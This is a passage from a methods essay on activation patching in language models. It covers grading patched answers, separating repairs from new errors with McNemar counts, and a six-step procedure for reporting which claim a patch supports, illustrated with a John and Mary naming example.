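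The experiment shifted activations along a direction instead of copying them from another run, but the same test would work for a patch. A patch that restored the prediction of the cause but left the prediction of the other effect at 50% would show full recovery on the first margin without restoring a belief that the model uses for both predictions.

### Solving the task

The most direct evidence for the claim that a patch makes the model solve a task is the patched model's written answers. Exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer, usually after minor clean-up such as converting both to lowercase. This works well when the prompt fixes the format, but it can mark "It was Mary" as wrong when the reference is "Mary".

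Kumaran and colleagues' study illustrates how much the grading method can matter. They asked Gemma for a second answer after it had checked its first one, and had GPT-4o grade both. Its grades agreed with string matching on 93.2% of the first answers, which were typically one to three tokens long, but on only 83.8% of the second answers, which often included reasoning or hedging. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points between the two answers, much less than the 16.2% of second answers on which the two methods disagreed. Many disagreements may cancel in an average, but a small patching effect on long answers is worth checking with a second grading method.

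An overall accuracy figure also combines repairs with new mistakes. The two can be separated by counting how many answers go from wrong to right and how many go from right to wrong. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, approximate counts follow from the accuracies and from McNemar's test, which they used to compare the first and second answers. Its statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

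where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of changes in each direction.

| Task | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (7,227) | 75.5% | 79.2% | about 310 | about 40 |
| Classifying how two sentences relate (9,888) | 71.6% | 73.9% | about 620 | about 400 |

The second attempt produced a modest gain on both tasks. On the trivia questions, it fixed nearly eight answers for each correct answer it changed to a wrong one, but on the sentence task it fixed only about three for every two. If a patch produced the sentence-task pattern, it would be misleading to summarize its 2.3-point gain as "the patch restores the task."

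A patching study can easily miss right-to-wrong changes. If the researcher keeps only prompt pairs on which the corrupted run is wrong, there are no right answers for a patch to change. The researcher can check for these changes by applying the same kind of patch to prompts that the model already answers correctly.

Discrete scores are less useful for finding components. On a question where Gemma's margin for "Y" over "N" equals the averages given above, 14.20 in the clean run and −4.15 in the corrupted run, a patch has to recover about 23% of the gap before the answer changes. Any component with a smaller effect scores zero. A component that changes the answer on 1% of 400 prompts changes only four answers, too few to distinguish from chance in the choice of prompts, whereas the margin can register a small shift on all 400. This supports Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to search with a continuous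 scalar and keep accuracy for testing the finished explanation.

### A reporting procedure

The following steps, in order, would let a reader check which claim a set of patches supports.

1. **State the claim.** "This head restores the model's confidence" and "this head restores the right name" need different evidence. The claim should also name the prompts and the position.

2. **Fix the scalar before the sweep.** Patching five tokens at each of 62 layers gives 310 sites, and eight scalars would give 2,480 scores. Some will look impressive by chance. It's fine to compute all eight, but the researcher should decide beforehand which one settles the claim.

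3. **Report the right answer and the foil separately.** Their logits show which one the patch moved, and their log-probabilities show whether the right answer actually became more likely.

4. **Cross-tabulate confidence against correctness.** Each patched run goes into one of four cells, according to whether its confidence is back near the clean value and whether its top answer is right. An average recovery score can't show how many runs are confident and wrong.

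5. **Add a patch from an unrelated prompt.** *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* offers a good design. The researchers replaced the newline's activation with one from a different question, on which the model had reported either similar or very different confidence. Both kinds of donor brought in foreign content, and the researchers matched them to the receiving prompts by length. Donors with different confidence moved the report towards their own level, beyond the disturbance caused by donors with similar confidence. For the John and Mary task, the corresponding control is a sentence of the same form about other people.

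6. **Check generated answers.** Let the patched model write its answer, and count the changes in each direction.

In the three-token example, entropy is a reasonable scalar for the claim that patch A restores confidence in the next token, and its recovery of slightly over 100% supports that claim. For the claim that patch A restores the right name, the scalar to fix in advance is the margin of "Mary" over "John", and its recovery is negative.

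The separate logits show that this comes from a rise in John's logit, and Mary's log-probability also falls. In the cross-tabulation, the run counts as a confident wrong answer. The whole-output measures also show that the patch did harm. KL divergence from the clean run grows from 1.14 to 3.15, a recovery of −177%, and the projection gives a recovery of −31%.

Patch A is only a list of logits, so it can't be tested with an unrelated prompt. In a real model, the researcher could patch in an activation from a sentence about Alice and Tom. If this raised John's logit just as much, it would suggest that the site has a general effect on confidence or on names.

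The model generates "John" both before and after the patch, so accuracy does not change. Patch A would have appeared harmless if accuracy were the only metric.
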